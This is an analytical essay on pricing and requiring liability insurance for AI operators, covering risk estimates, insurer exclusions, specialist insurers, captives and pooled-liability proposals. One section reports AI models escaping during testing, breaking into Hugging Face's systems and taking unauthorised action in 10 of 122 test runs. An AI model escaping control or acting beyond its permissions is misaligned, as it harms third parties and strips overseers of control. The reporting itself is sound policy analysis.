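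Broader surveys are even harder for an insurer to use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that 272 researchers put a 12% chance on dangerous AI capabilities causing over a million deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. At Righetti's value per life, 50 deaths would cost about $0.4 billion, so the definition's two thresholds differ by a factor of 240.

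These figures describe the combined danger from all attackers and all AI systems, so an insurer would have to estimate how much of it one operator adds.

### Scenarios and underwriters

All these models start from a disaster that someone has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the bigger gap is the disasters no one has thought of. People tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has. A catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid, for example, would cause about 10,000 times more disruption than any on record, according to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*.

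*Dark Speculation* borrows a standard insurance formula in which total losses are the sum of the losses from each event. The expected yearly loss from one kind of disaster is λ × E[Z], where λ is the average number of such events per year and E[Z] is the average loss from each. If that kind of disaster has never happened, an estimate based on history alone puts λ at zero. If an underwriter judges that it will happen once in 5,000 years and cost $50 billion, the expected loss rises by $10 million a year.

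Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed account of an imagined catastrophe. Underwriters would then estimate its probability and cost, and the agency would combine their answers with earlier ones, publish the result and start on the next scenario. In its yearly terrorism exercise, the Treasury asks insurers to estimate the loss but not the probability.

The writers and the underwriters should be different people, because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is probably a bad judge of how likely it is. The underwriters can also reduce exaggerated fears, since they have to assign a low probability to a far-fetched story.

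The process would not be expensive. In a 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues put the government's cost for the Treasury's terrorism programme at $4 million to $7 million a year. They accept that AI disasters might be global, or might set one another off, in ways that a scenario about a single city does not capture. Publishing misuse scenarios would also be a problem, because a scenario detailed enough for an underwriter might be useful to a criminal. An agency would probably have to show the full text only to vetted underwriters, which would make it harder for outsiders to challenge the resulting figure.

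Better scenarios would give an insurer a fuller list of possible losses. But without a record of past losses, two careful underwriters could still reach estimates for the same scenario that differ by a factor of ten.

### What a safeguard is worth to an insurer

A factor of ten can decide whether a premium changes an operator's behaviour. Suppose misuse of one operator's system would cause a $20 billion loss, and the operator would be liable for all of it. The table shows the expected cost at three probabilities, and the discount the operator should get for a safeguard that halves each probability.

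| Yearly chance of the loss | Expected cost per year | Fair discount for halving the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | $10 million |

If the safeguard costs $3 million a year, the discount pays for it only when the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 3,300. At 1 in 100,000, the discount would not pay for one engineer. Righetti's 90% range for the higher probability spans a factor of almost 90, so an insurer could not use a model of that kind to determine which row an operator belonged in.

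An insurer that thought all three probabilities equally likely would average them and expect to pay $7.4 million a year. Nine-tenths of that comes from the highest probability. If the insurer gave the highest probability a weight of one in ten instead of one in three, and split the rest equally between the other two, its estimate would fall to $3 million. The premium therefore depends mostly on how much weight the underwriter gives the most pessimistic expert, and evidence can do little to settle that.

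A regulator can compare operators more reliably than it can estimate the probability of a disaster, for example by measuring how often testers can extract dangerous answers from each system. It could fix a total charge for the industry and divide it in proportion to those results, without knowing the true probability of a disaster. If ten operators with equal results owed $100 million between them, each would pay $10 million. If one halved its failure rate and the others did not change, it would pay about $5.3 million. The saving of about $4.7 million would more than cover a $3 million safeguard.

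The total would still be a political choice, operators might train their systems to pass the test, and the regulator would need a separate score for security against theft.

### Setting the required amount without a market price

A regulator must also decide how much cover to require. For commercial space launches, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the amount using a calculation called maximum probable loss. The eCFR reproduces the rules, in Part 440 of Title 14, as they stood in August 2026.

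The maximum probable loss is the largest loss that the FAA can reasonably expect from a launch. The rules count a loss as "reasonably expected" if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million for harm to the public, or at least 1 in 100,000 for harm to government property and staff. The company sends the FAA details of its vehicle and flight, and the FAA has 90 days to produce a figure.

The calculation uses software that simulates tens of thousands of possible accidents, as an industry advisory committee explains in the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024). The simulations show how likely losses of each size are, so the FAA can find the loss at the threshold probability. The FAA counts $3 million for each casualty, and the result is often around $100 million.

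The company must then insure for the calculated amount, up to $500 million or the most that the world market offers at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. Above the insured amount, the law provides for the government to pay claims of up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. If the calculated amount is too low, taxpayers bear more of the risk. FAA's *CSLCA Section102 Report to Congress* (2021) notes that the calculation's accuracy directly affects the chance that the government will have to pay. GAO had recommended that FAA review the method periodically.

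An AI regulator could apply the same procedure to one year of operation instead of one launch. The table gives a hypothetical operator's chances of causing losses of different sizes.

| Loss of at least | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10 million |

The operator would need $10 billion of cover with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, and $1 trillion with the threshold for public harm from launches. An operator that halved every probability in the table would need half as much cover at any threshold, so under this method greater safety reduces the amount of insurance an operator needs as well as its price.

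The launch industry recognizes how much the threshold matters, and the advisory committee wants the FAA to relax it to 1 in 1 million. That change would cut the hypothetical AI operator's requirement by 90%. The committee also complains that the FAA refused it full access to the reports behind the calculations, so companies cannot easily check a figure or learn how to reduce it.

The method works for rockets because engineers know where debris is likely to fall and how many people live there. Misuse of AI depends on criminals' choices, which can't be calculated in the same way. An AI regulator would have to fill in the table from models like Righetti's, which are least reliable for the rare, enormous losses that the threshold picks out. The regulator would at least have a published rule and a figure that operators could contest, which is easier to defend than requiring whatever coverage insurers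 happen to offer.

### Tracing harm to one operator's answers

A sound premium requires both a good estimate of the total danger and courts that can connect a disaster to the operator that contributed to it. That connection is easier to establish for a system that only answers questions than for one that acts by itself, because the answering system's whole contribution is text that the operator can store. If the operator also verifies its customers' identities, its logs will record what the system told a suspect and when. Kierans and colleagues point to aircraft software as a model, because its safety standard requires records that auditors can trace through the software's whole life.

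Investigators cannot tell from logs whether the suspect could have learned the same things elsewhere, so causation would remain in dispute. An operator could be liable for all of a $20 billion loss or none of it on very similar facts. Logs also help only once investigators have a suspect. Some people Halstead and Righetti surveyed thought that supervised access would help operators spot suspicious patterns, but that malicious users would still be hard to tell from legitimate researchers.

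Logs only partly ease the problem of harm that appears years later. Insurance for an orbital launch can end about 30 days after liftoff, because most of the danger has passed by then, but a scientific answer stays useful for as long as someone keeps it. A licence could require operators to store logs for decades and to hold policies that cover any harm from answers given in the policy year, whenever the harm occurs. Insurers would then have to hold money for claims over every past year's answers, and the risk would continue after an operator closed.

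An operator's logs can't help trace misuse of a stolen model, because the thief runs a private copy with no customer checks or records. The thief may also remove the model's safeguards. Many of Halstead and Righetti's respondents worried that skilled attackers would do this and sell the results, and noted that supervised access does not fully prevent it. Investigators might not be able to tell which company's model the criminal had used. An imitation is slightly easier to detect if a rival builds it by collecting huge numbers of the system's answers, since the operator's logs would show the unusual traffic. Once the imitation is built, though, the operator can't monitor its use either. A charge paid in advance would cover both cases, because it does not depend on tracing the misuse.

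Keeping logs also does not reduce a loss that is too large for any insurer to cover. Righetti's central estimate for a single epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, or about $21 trillion at the report's value per life. That is more than 1,200 times what the Price-Anderson layers could pay.

As with reactors, the premium would not reflect losses above the policy limit. If one $500 million policy covered every AI operator, the rise from 0.15% to 1.0% in Righetti's model would add about $4.3 million a year to the insurer's expected payments, although it adds roughly $100 billion a year to expected harm. In the $20 billion example, a $500 million limit would reduce the fair discount for halving the risk to between $2,500 and $250,000.

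A government charge has no policy limit, so it could in principle reflect the whole harm. Charging operators $100 billion a year would probably stop them from selling the system. That might be the right outcome, since the estimate assumes that they add no new safeguards, and the charge would give them a very strong reason to prove that their safeguards work. In the 2025 survey, the median expert thought that protections against misuse of AI models, together with compulsory screening by companies that make genetic material, would cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. AI operators control only some of those measures, so a charge based on the total risk would also bill them for other industries' failures.

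## The market for AI liability insurance

At the end of 2026, AI companies can buy liability insurance, but in amounts far below what serious misuse could cost. Specialist insurers offer tens of millions of dollars in coverage per customer, and the largest developers have obtained a few hundred million. Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from the ordinary policies that might otherwise have covered it.

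### What ordinary policies leave out

Most American businesses rely on commercial general liability insurance when someone sues them over an injury or damaged property. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" coverage to insurers' experience with hacking about twenty years ago, when they found they were covering losses they had never priced and began to exclude them.

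The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording most of these insurers use. Its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The table shows how they might affect an AI operator, based on Verisk's descriptions in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

| Form | Harm it excludes if it arises out of generative AI | Claim by people hurt in an attack that used the operator's answers |
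|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Not excluded by this form |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | Excluded if the answers count as a product or completed work |

CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based system or model that has learned from data and can create content or responses, including text and code. A system that answers scientific questions would almost certainly meet this definition.

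Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes one from W. R. Berkley that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An insurer could invoke it merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. AIG and Great American have also filed exclusions. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but says it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

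More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, as AIG's position shows, so these figures overstate how much coverage they have already withdrawn.

Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading to professional liability policies, which a company that sells scientific answers might depend on. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, interviews Erin Kenneally, who says that many companies have lost AI cover without realising it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk.

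In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate policy. Of the 112 combinations, the policy excluded the risk in 90, gave limited cover in 9 and covered it in 13. These counts understate companies' protection, because a company is protected against a risk if any one of its policies covers it. For example, cyber insurance covered privacy breaches involving AI even though other policies did not. General and product liability policies still covered bodily injury and property damage from AI defects, but insurers can now remove that cover with the CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 endorsements.

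John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that where AI merely changes an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. If an engineer used AI to check a bridge design and the bridge collapsed, the engineer and the insurer could argue for years about whether the collapse arose out of AI. Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has a reason to oppose exclusions. Doyle also said there had been very few claims so far.

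A scientific AI operator would have less doubt about what its policy covers, but it would be worse off. AI is its whole product, so a broad AI exclusion would plainly apply to almost any claim against it.

### How one failure becomes thousands of claims

Like cyber insurers, insurers of AI risk facing many claims at once, because thousands of companies now build their products on a handful of models. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

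Suppose an insurer sells a $10 million policy to each of 1,000 companies, and each company has a 1% chance every year of a claim for the full amount.

| | The companies fail independently | All the companies use one model and fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Typical year | About 10 claims, $100 million | No claims |
| Worst year in a hundred | About 18 claims, $180 million | 1,000 claims, $10 billion |

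The expected claims are the same, but if the companies fail together, the insurer needs about $10 billion of capital to pay the claims. If investors wanted a 5% annual return for risking that capital, it would cost the insurer $500 million a year, five times the expected claims. The insurer would have to charge several times as much for the same policies or sell far fewer of them.

Catastrophic misuse of even one operator's system could cause losses across several types of insurance at once. A pathogen attack, for example, would lead to claims on life, health and business policies as well as on the operator's liability policy. Many of the same reinsurers cover all of these policies, so they would have a reason to limit their exposure to the operator however good its safeguards were.

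CSIS thinks the private market cannot cover such losses alone and proposes a federal backstop. It also notes that a nuclear accident happens at one known site, while a defect in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator.

### Insurers that specialise in AI

Several companies sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Armilla AI designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers that carry the risk, including Chaucer and Axis Capital, which run syndicates (underwriting groups) at Lloyd's of London. Its policies cover up to $25 million per customer when AI systems perform badly, give false answers or break regulations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million in coverage. Testudo, which began selling AI insurance in January 2026, covers lawsuits against medium-sized and large companies that use generative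 AI.

Established insurers have also entered the market. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. AXA XL covers some losses from a customer's own generative AI, such as those caused by data poisoning, but excludes customers that use someone else's system. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse.

Munich Re's approach comes closest to a risk-based premium, because the company evaluates a system before insuring it. One product it covers, a tool that screens mortgage applications, handles so many that its error rate soon becomes clear. But an AI model's error rate on ordinary questions would be very little evidence of whether a determined criminal could extract instructions for a weapon.

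Most checks are less thorough. Beazley requires customers to answer questions about how they manage AI. Cyber insurers used the same method and learned little about their customers' security. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market in mid-2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion because insurers collected little data about AI. Insurers often did not know whether a customer was using AI.

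These products mainly cover errors, poor performance and ordinary lawsuits. Their limits alone would make them almost irrelevant to a catastrophe, since $50 million would cover only 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. Trout says insurers do not want to explicitly cover AI catastrophes.

It is also unclear how many companies want to buy cover. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who decide on corporate insurance, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports that Neil Kessler, who runs the specialist broker CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognise the danger but may not spend money on it until they see real losses. A licence condition requiring cover would solve the problem of weak demand, but it would not make insurers offer the cover.

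### Price and capacity for the largest developers

According to figures Trout gathered from insurers in mid-2025, a few hundred million dollars of cover cost roughly 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, and little was available beyond $500 million. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. At Trout's rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. In September 2026, CSIS still estimated that a leading developer could buy cover only up to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

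Those rates are about 27 to 45 times the rates reactor operators pay for their site policies. The calculation that gave one full claim per reactor site every 455 years gives one every 10 to 17 years at these rates. Insurers are presumably thinking of copyright cases and other ordinary lawsuits rather than a disaster that might happen once in 1,000 years.

The high price therefore gives an operator little reason to prevent catastrophic misuse. Suppose an operator's $300 million policy covered misuse, and the yearly chance of a disaster large enough to use it up was 1 in 1,000. The insurer's expected cost would be $300,000 a year, or between 1% and 1.7% of the premium. A safeguard that halved the risk would earn a fair discount of $150,000, which is probably less than the operator could save by settling one copyright dispute.

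### Whether Anthropic could pay

The largest developers have become much richer since Trout collected those figures. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. The company had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its reported loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year came from revaluing notes as its shares rose in value. It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

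Investors bought about $81 billion of shares in Anthropic's flotation in November, and the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day, the Associated Press reported. Some of the $81 billion may have gone to existing stockholders instead of the company, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says they would sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

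A company with $131 billion could pay in full for the $10 billion disaster in the earlier example, where having $7.5 billion at stake was enough to make every precaution worthwhile. A $500 million policy would increase what the company could pay by less than 0.4%. For losses of this size, the threat of full liability matters much more to such a company than any insurance it could buy.

Anthropic would still be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages it owed, after a sufficiently large disaster. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the company failed, some of those suppliers would compete with victims for its assets. Suppose that victims and suppliers were each owed $200 billion, and the company had $131 billion to split equally between the two groups. Victims would receive $65.5 billion, less than a third of what they were owed.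 A company with such large spending plans could also have much less cash a year later, so a licensing body that relied on an operator's own assets would need to check them often.

Anthropic tells investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). In its S-1, the company adds that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also warns that its most capable models could help malicious people pursue dangerous weapons, and that its safeguards might fail. The warnings extend to harms that no court could compensate, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include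 human extinction*, 2026). Companies have good legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in an S-1, so the warnings do not indicate how likely Anthropic thinks these dangers are.

Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover the full cost of an ordinary lawsuit, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given unlimited indemnities and that insuring its directors and officers against lawsuits is becoming more expensive. The settlement was about 1% of the company's cash but three times the most cover that Trout found insurers willing to sell.

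### Captives and the position of small operators

A large company that cannot buy enough insurance can create its own insurer, called a captive. It puts money into a subsidiary, which issues the parent a policy and collects premiums. Google, Meta and Microsoft have used captives for some of their cyber and online liability risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored the idea.

A captive may help victims a little, because money held in a regulated subsidiary is harder for the parent to spend on something else. It also creates no moral hazard for the risk it keeps, since the owner still bears the loss. But the parent pays the premium to itself, so a higher premium for poor security costs it nothing overall. CSIS calls a captive a "balance sheet partition" and says it does not give anyone else more cover. Trout adds that a captive is not independent enough to act as a real check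 on its owner, and would bar companies from using one to meet an insurance requirement.

Captives can buy reinsurance, which brings in an outside underwriter. If a captive issued a $1 billion policy and reinsured $400 million of it, the reinsurer would have a reason to inspect the operator. But the reinsurer would worry about the same catastrophes as any other insurer and could exclude them.

Small operators cannot afford a captive insurer large enough to provide meaningful cover, and insurance would cost them far more relative to their income. If the annual premium were 10% of the policy limit, a $500 million policy would cost Anthropic $50 million a year, about 0.3% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. At the same rate, $50 million of cover would cost $5 million a year, half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year. A licence that required the same large policy from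 everyone would drive out all but the richest developers.

Contracts further weaken the position of small operators. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. The limit doesn't apply to intellectual property claims, which the developers promise to cover, but it does apply to claims for deaths or injuries.

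Suppose a small company with $20 million in assets pays a developer $3 million a year for its model and uses it to sell scientific answers. A customer's misuse causes $200 million of harm, and a court holds the small company liable. The company could collect at most $3 million from the developer and, if its policy covered misuse, $50 million from its insurer. Even if it also spent all its assets, victims would be $127 million short. The victims never signed the small company's contract with the developer, so they could also sue the developer directly, but they would have to persuade a court that the developer shared the blame.

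### The break-ins of 2026 as a test of cover

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Other developers later disclosed similar incidents. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. These were failures of control rather than misuse by customers, but here too it was unclear whether anyone's insurance would pay.

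Verisk's Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, before either Hugging Face or OpenAI had disclosed the break-in. CSIS treats new exclusions as the market's response to the break-in, which may have encouraged insurers to adopt them but cannot have been the reason for drafting them.

Existing policies leave room for dispute over whether they cover damage by AI agents. A review of the break-in, with contributions from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised them to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy might not cover damage by an AI agent. In a July report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that did not mention the agents and had not priced the risk. Insurers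 who believe that estimate have a strong reason to add exclusions when they renew policies.

The incidents also gave insurers some of the evidence they lack, such as the rate of 10 in 122. But developers restrict access to their most dangerous models, so underwriters often cannot test them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A scientific AI licence could give vetted underwriters access to the system or to a regulator's test results.

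Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed by the time CSIS published its paper in September. A liability insurer would not normally have to pay until OpenAI was legally liable or the insurer had approved a settlement.

It is still unclear whether a developer is liable in such a case. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents for deciding who should pay when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be. The same uncertainty applies to users who instruct a model to do something harmful. Until courts or legislators resolve it, an insurer's price will depend as much on its lawyers' guesses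 about liability as on the operator's safeguards.

California's suit against OpenAI over the break-in alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in November. An insurer might cite that allegation to deny OpenAI coverage, because liability policies usually exclude harm that the customer expected or intended. Most business policies last a year, so any effect of the suit on prices and terms would appear mainly in 2027.

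## Proposals to require insurance or pooled liability from AI operators

In November 2025 Yoshua Bengio, first author of the Scientist AI proposal, called on governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. Other writers have gone further and suggested who should pay, for what harm and up to what limit.

Trout proposed capped liability with compulsory insurance in 2024 and described an insurance mandate in more detail in a 2025 article. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, would make rival developers pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would divide losses among private insurers, an industry pool and the federal government. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants uncapped liability, with heavy damages for near misses. CSIS wants Congress to design a federal backstop now but not authorise it until there is data on losses.

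| Proposal | Harm covered | Who pays first | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout (2024) | Events that caused, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses | The developer's compulsory insurance, up to a legal cap | The government, for risks that nobody can insure |
| Trout (2025) | Named catastrophes, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure | A policy of at least about $2 billion | The developer, unless the law also caps its liability |
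| Friedman | Catastrophes too expensive for one developer | The responsible developer | The other frontier developers, in proportion to their riskiness |
| Stetler | Harm from frontier models | Private insurance, and an industry pool for recurring smaller losses | Federally backed reinsurance |
| Weil | Catastrophes and near misses | The developer's compulsory insurance | The developer, without a cap |
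| CSIS | Catastrophic losses that hit many companies at once | Private cover, then an industry pool | The federal government |

### A cap with insurance beneath it

Under Trout's 2024 plan, a frontier developer would be strictly liable for what Trout calls a critical AI occurrence. A legislature could define these events by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the weapon involved or the target. The developer could still argue that the claimant had wrongly caused the harm or failed to limit it, but could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful. The parties would therefore not have to argue over whether the developer's customer screening was reasonable, which could otherwise take up much of a misuse case.

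Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. This works when the developer runs its own model, but if a small company rents the model and sells scientific answers, victims could not sue that company, even though it decides which customers to accept. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that exclusive liability generally lets the liable party recover money from others afterwards. A developer could use that right against a reseller with lax screening, although it could not recover much from one with $20 million in assets.

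Trout treats $200 billion as a rough ceiling for a useful liability cap, which is more than the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand in October 2026. But Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars and may well be able to pay more than $200 billion, so the cap would reduce what Google has to pay for the worst disasters.

A bigger problem is that insurers offer at most about $500 million in coverage, which is 0.25% of a $200 billion cap. Even at 6% of the policy limit, the low end of the price range Trout found, full coverage would cost $12 billion a year. If a legislature adopted the plan today, the cap would probably take full effect with very little of the insurance that is supposed to justify it.

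### A narrow mandate and a mutual

Trout's 2025 article takes the shortage of cover more seriously. It compares a mandate that is likely to fail with one that might work.

The weak version would require a wide range of AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Almost any insurer would qualify, and insurers could write their own exclusions. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business and to wait for claims before studying the risk closely. The largest developers would insure themselves through captive insurers. Insurers would almost certainly exclude biological and chemical weapons, so a scientific AI operator could comply fully and still have no cover for the misuse that matters most.

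A better insurance requirement would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least about $2 billion of coverage for specific catastrophes, without the usual exclusions, from an insurer with a strong financial rating. Captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure, would not qualify.

In the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, an operator chose the $2 million option once it had $4 billion at stake and the $5 million option once it had $7.5 billion at stake. A $2 billion policy at a risk-based price adds $2 billion to what the operator itself could lose. An operator with $1 billion in assets would have $3 billion at stake and would still choose neither option. One with $8 billion would already have chosen the $5 million option without the policy. The policy would improve the choices only of operators with $2 billion to $4 billion in assets,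 or $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion. It would have more effect on choices if the possible disaster were smaller, but $2 billion is too little to change what most operators do in this example.

It is also four times what the market now offers. Trout suggests that the government should encourage frontier developers to form a mutual, and threaten to force insurers into a joint underwriting association if the developers don't. In such an association, insurers collectively cover a risk that none of them wants alone. Trout expects the mutual to spend more on preventing losses, and to be cheaper because it would return its surplus to members. Developers could also lend it their engineers.

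Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue for a mutual insurer in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They say that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage frontier AI's risks, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Their proposed mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research.

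Reviews of this kind seem well suited to cases of misuse. If a customer got past one operator's filter, engineers at another could check whether the same trick worked on their own system. A court settlement would not prompt them to do this. But if a licence required membership in the mutual, existing operators could keep out a competitor by refusing to insure it, so the licensing body would need the power to make the mutual accept any applicant that met its published standards.

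*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an earlier opinion article by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how customers can create demand for such guarantees. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its AI tools against copyright claims, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, which sells AI insurance, so they would benefit from wider demand. The example also has limited relevance to misuse, because Microsoft's customers wanted protection for themselves, whereas the victims of a pathogen attack would mostly be strangers to the operator, so a mandate would be necessary.

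### Sharing losses among six operators

The nuclear pool can raise about $15 billion because it has 95 reactors. If only six companies held scientific AI licences, each would have to promise $2.5 billion to match it. That is 16 times the payment for one reactor, although a company with ten large reactors is already liable for up to about $1.6 billion. The richest AI developers could afford $2.5 billion, but a specialist company with $1 billion in assets could not.

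A small pool is also fragile because each default would remove a sixth of its money. If the operators could spread their payments over time as reactor owners do, each would pay about $391 million a year. Victims of a $15 billion attack might then wait more than six years for the last of the money.

Reactors at different companies rarely fail at the same time, but AI systems might. Someone who finds a way past one operator's filter can try it on the others the same day, and may get part of the information they want from each. The table shows how much the six operators could owe if an attacker used several of their systems, depending on whether the law counts the attack as one incident or one per system.

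| Systems the attacker used | Each operator owes, one incident | Each operator owes, separate incidents | Pool total, separate incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $15 billion |
| 3 | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $45 billion |
| 6 | $2.5 billion | $15 billion | $90 billion |

Counting each attack separately entitles victims to more money, but operators would be likely to default because they would all face claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) suggests that mutual pools are plausible in sectors whose members face similar AI risks. Scientific AI operators would fit that description well, but their similarity also means that one attack technique could harm all of them.

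Friedman's proposal differs from the nuclear pool in two ways. The other companies pay only when the damage exceeds what the responsible company can pay, or some other set threshold, and each pays in proportion to its riskiness. Friedman borrows the structure from the state associations that pay claims when an insurer fails.

Suppose an operator causes $40 billion of harm and can pay only $10 billion. The other five operators owe the remaining $30 billion. If their risk scores are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the riskiest owes $12 billion and the two safest owe $3 billion each. Halving its score beforehand would have cut the riskiest operator's share to $7.5 billion, whereas Price-Anderson gives a reactor owner no comparable reward for reducing risk.

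Friedman suggests calculating the score from factors such as computing power and revenue from AI products, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges banks according to financial and risk measures. But computing power and revenue mainly reflect a company's size. An operator would owe less if it lost half its customers, but not if it doubled its spending on customer screening. For scientific AI, the formula would need to include test results, such as how often testers extract dangerous answers.

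The proposal also adds little direct deterrence for the company that causes the disaster, which loses everything with or without the pool. It relies on rivals to watch that company. If such a disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the operator with the $12 billion share would face an average cost of $12 million a year, and could reasonably spend several million on prevention. To do so, it would need access to its rivals' systems, but they would resist giving up trade secrets. Agreements among competitors might also break antitrust law unless Congress made an exception.

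Stetler's industry pool would cover recurring losses that are not catastrophic, and the government would reinsure the extreme ones. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, the industry pays before the government does in a severe accident. Under Stetler's plan, a pathogen attack would exhaust the operator's private policy, and the federal government would then bear most of the remaining loss, so operators would have little financial reason to care about one another's screening. The pool might suit everyday claims over wrong answers much better than claims over misuse.

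### Making operators pay for near misses

Weil proposes that after a near miss, a developer should pay for the expected loss from the catastrophe that might have happened. The reason is that no court can collect damages for a large enough catastrophe once it occurs. Trout and colleagues describe the proposal as an expansion of punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm actually done.

Suppose the police arrest a man with an unfinished pathogen that he designed with a scientific AI system. The actual damage is $5 million, but a court estimates that one in 100 such plots would succeed and cause $1 trillion of harm. Punitive damages of $10 billion would equal the expected harm per plot. An operator with $131 billion could pay that in full, but could pay only about 13% of the $1 trillion if a plot succeeded. If only half of these plots came to light, the damages would have to be $20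 billion for each one discovered.

This is the only proposal in the table that charges companies for harm far beyond their assets before the harm happens. It also produces evidence more often, because near misses should be more common than disasters. But the award depends on the court's estimate of how likely a plot was to succeed. If one plot in 1,000 would succeed, the right award is $1 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures. The operator would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so a licence would need a separate penalty for concealment.

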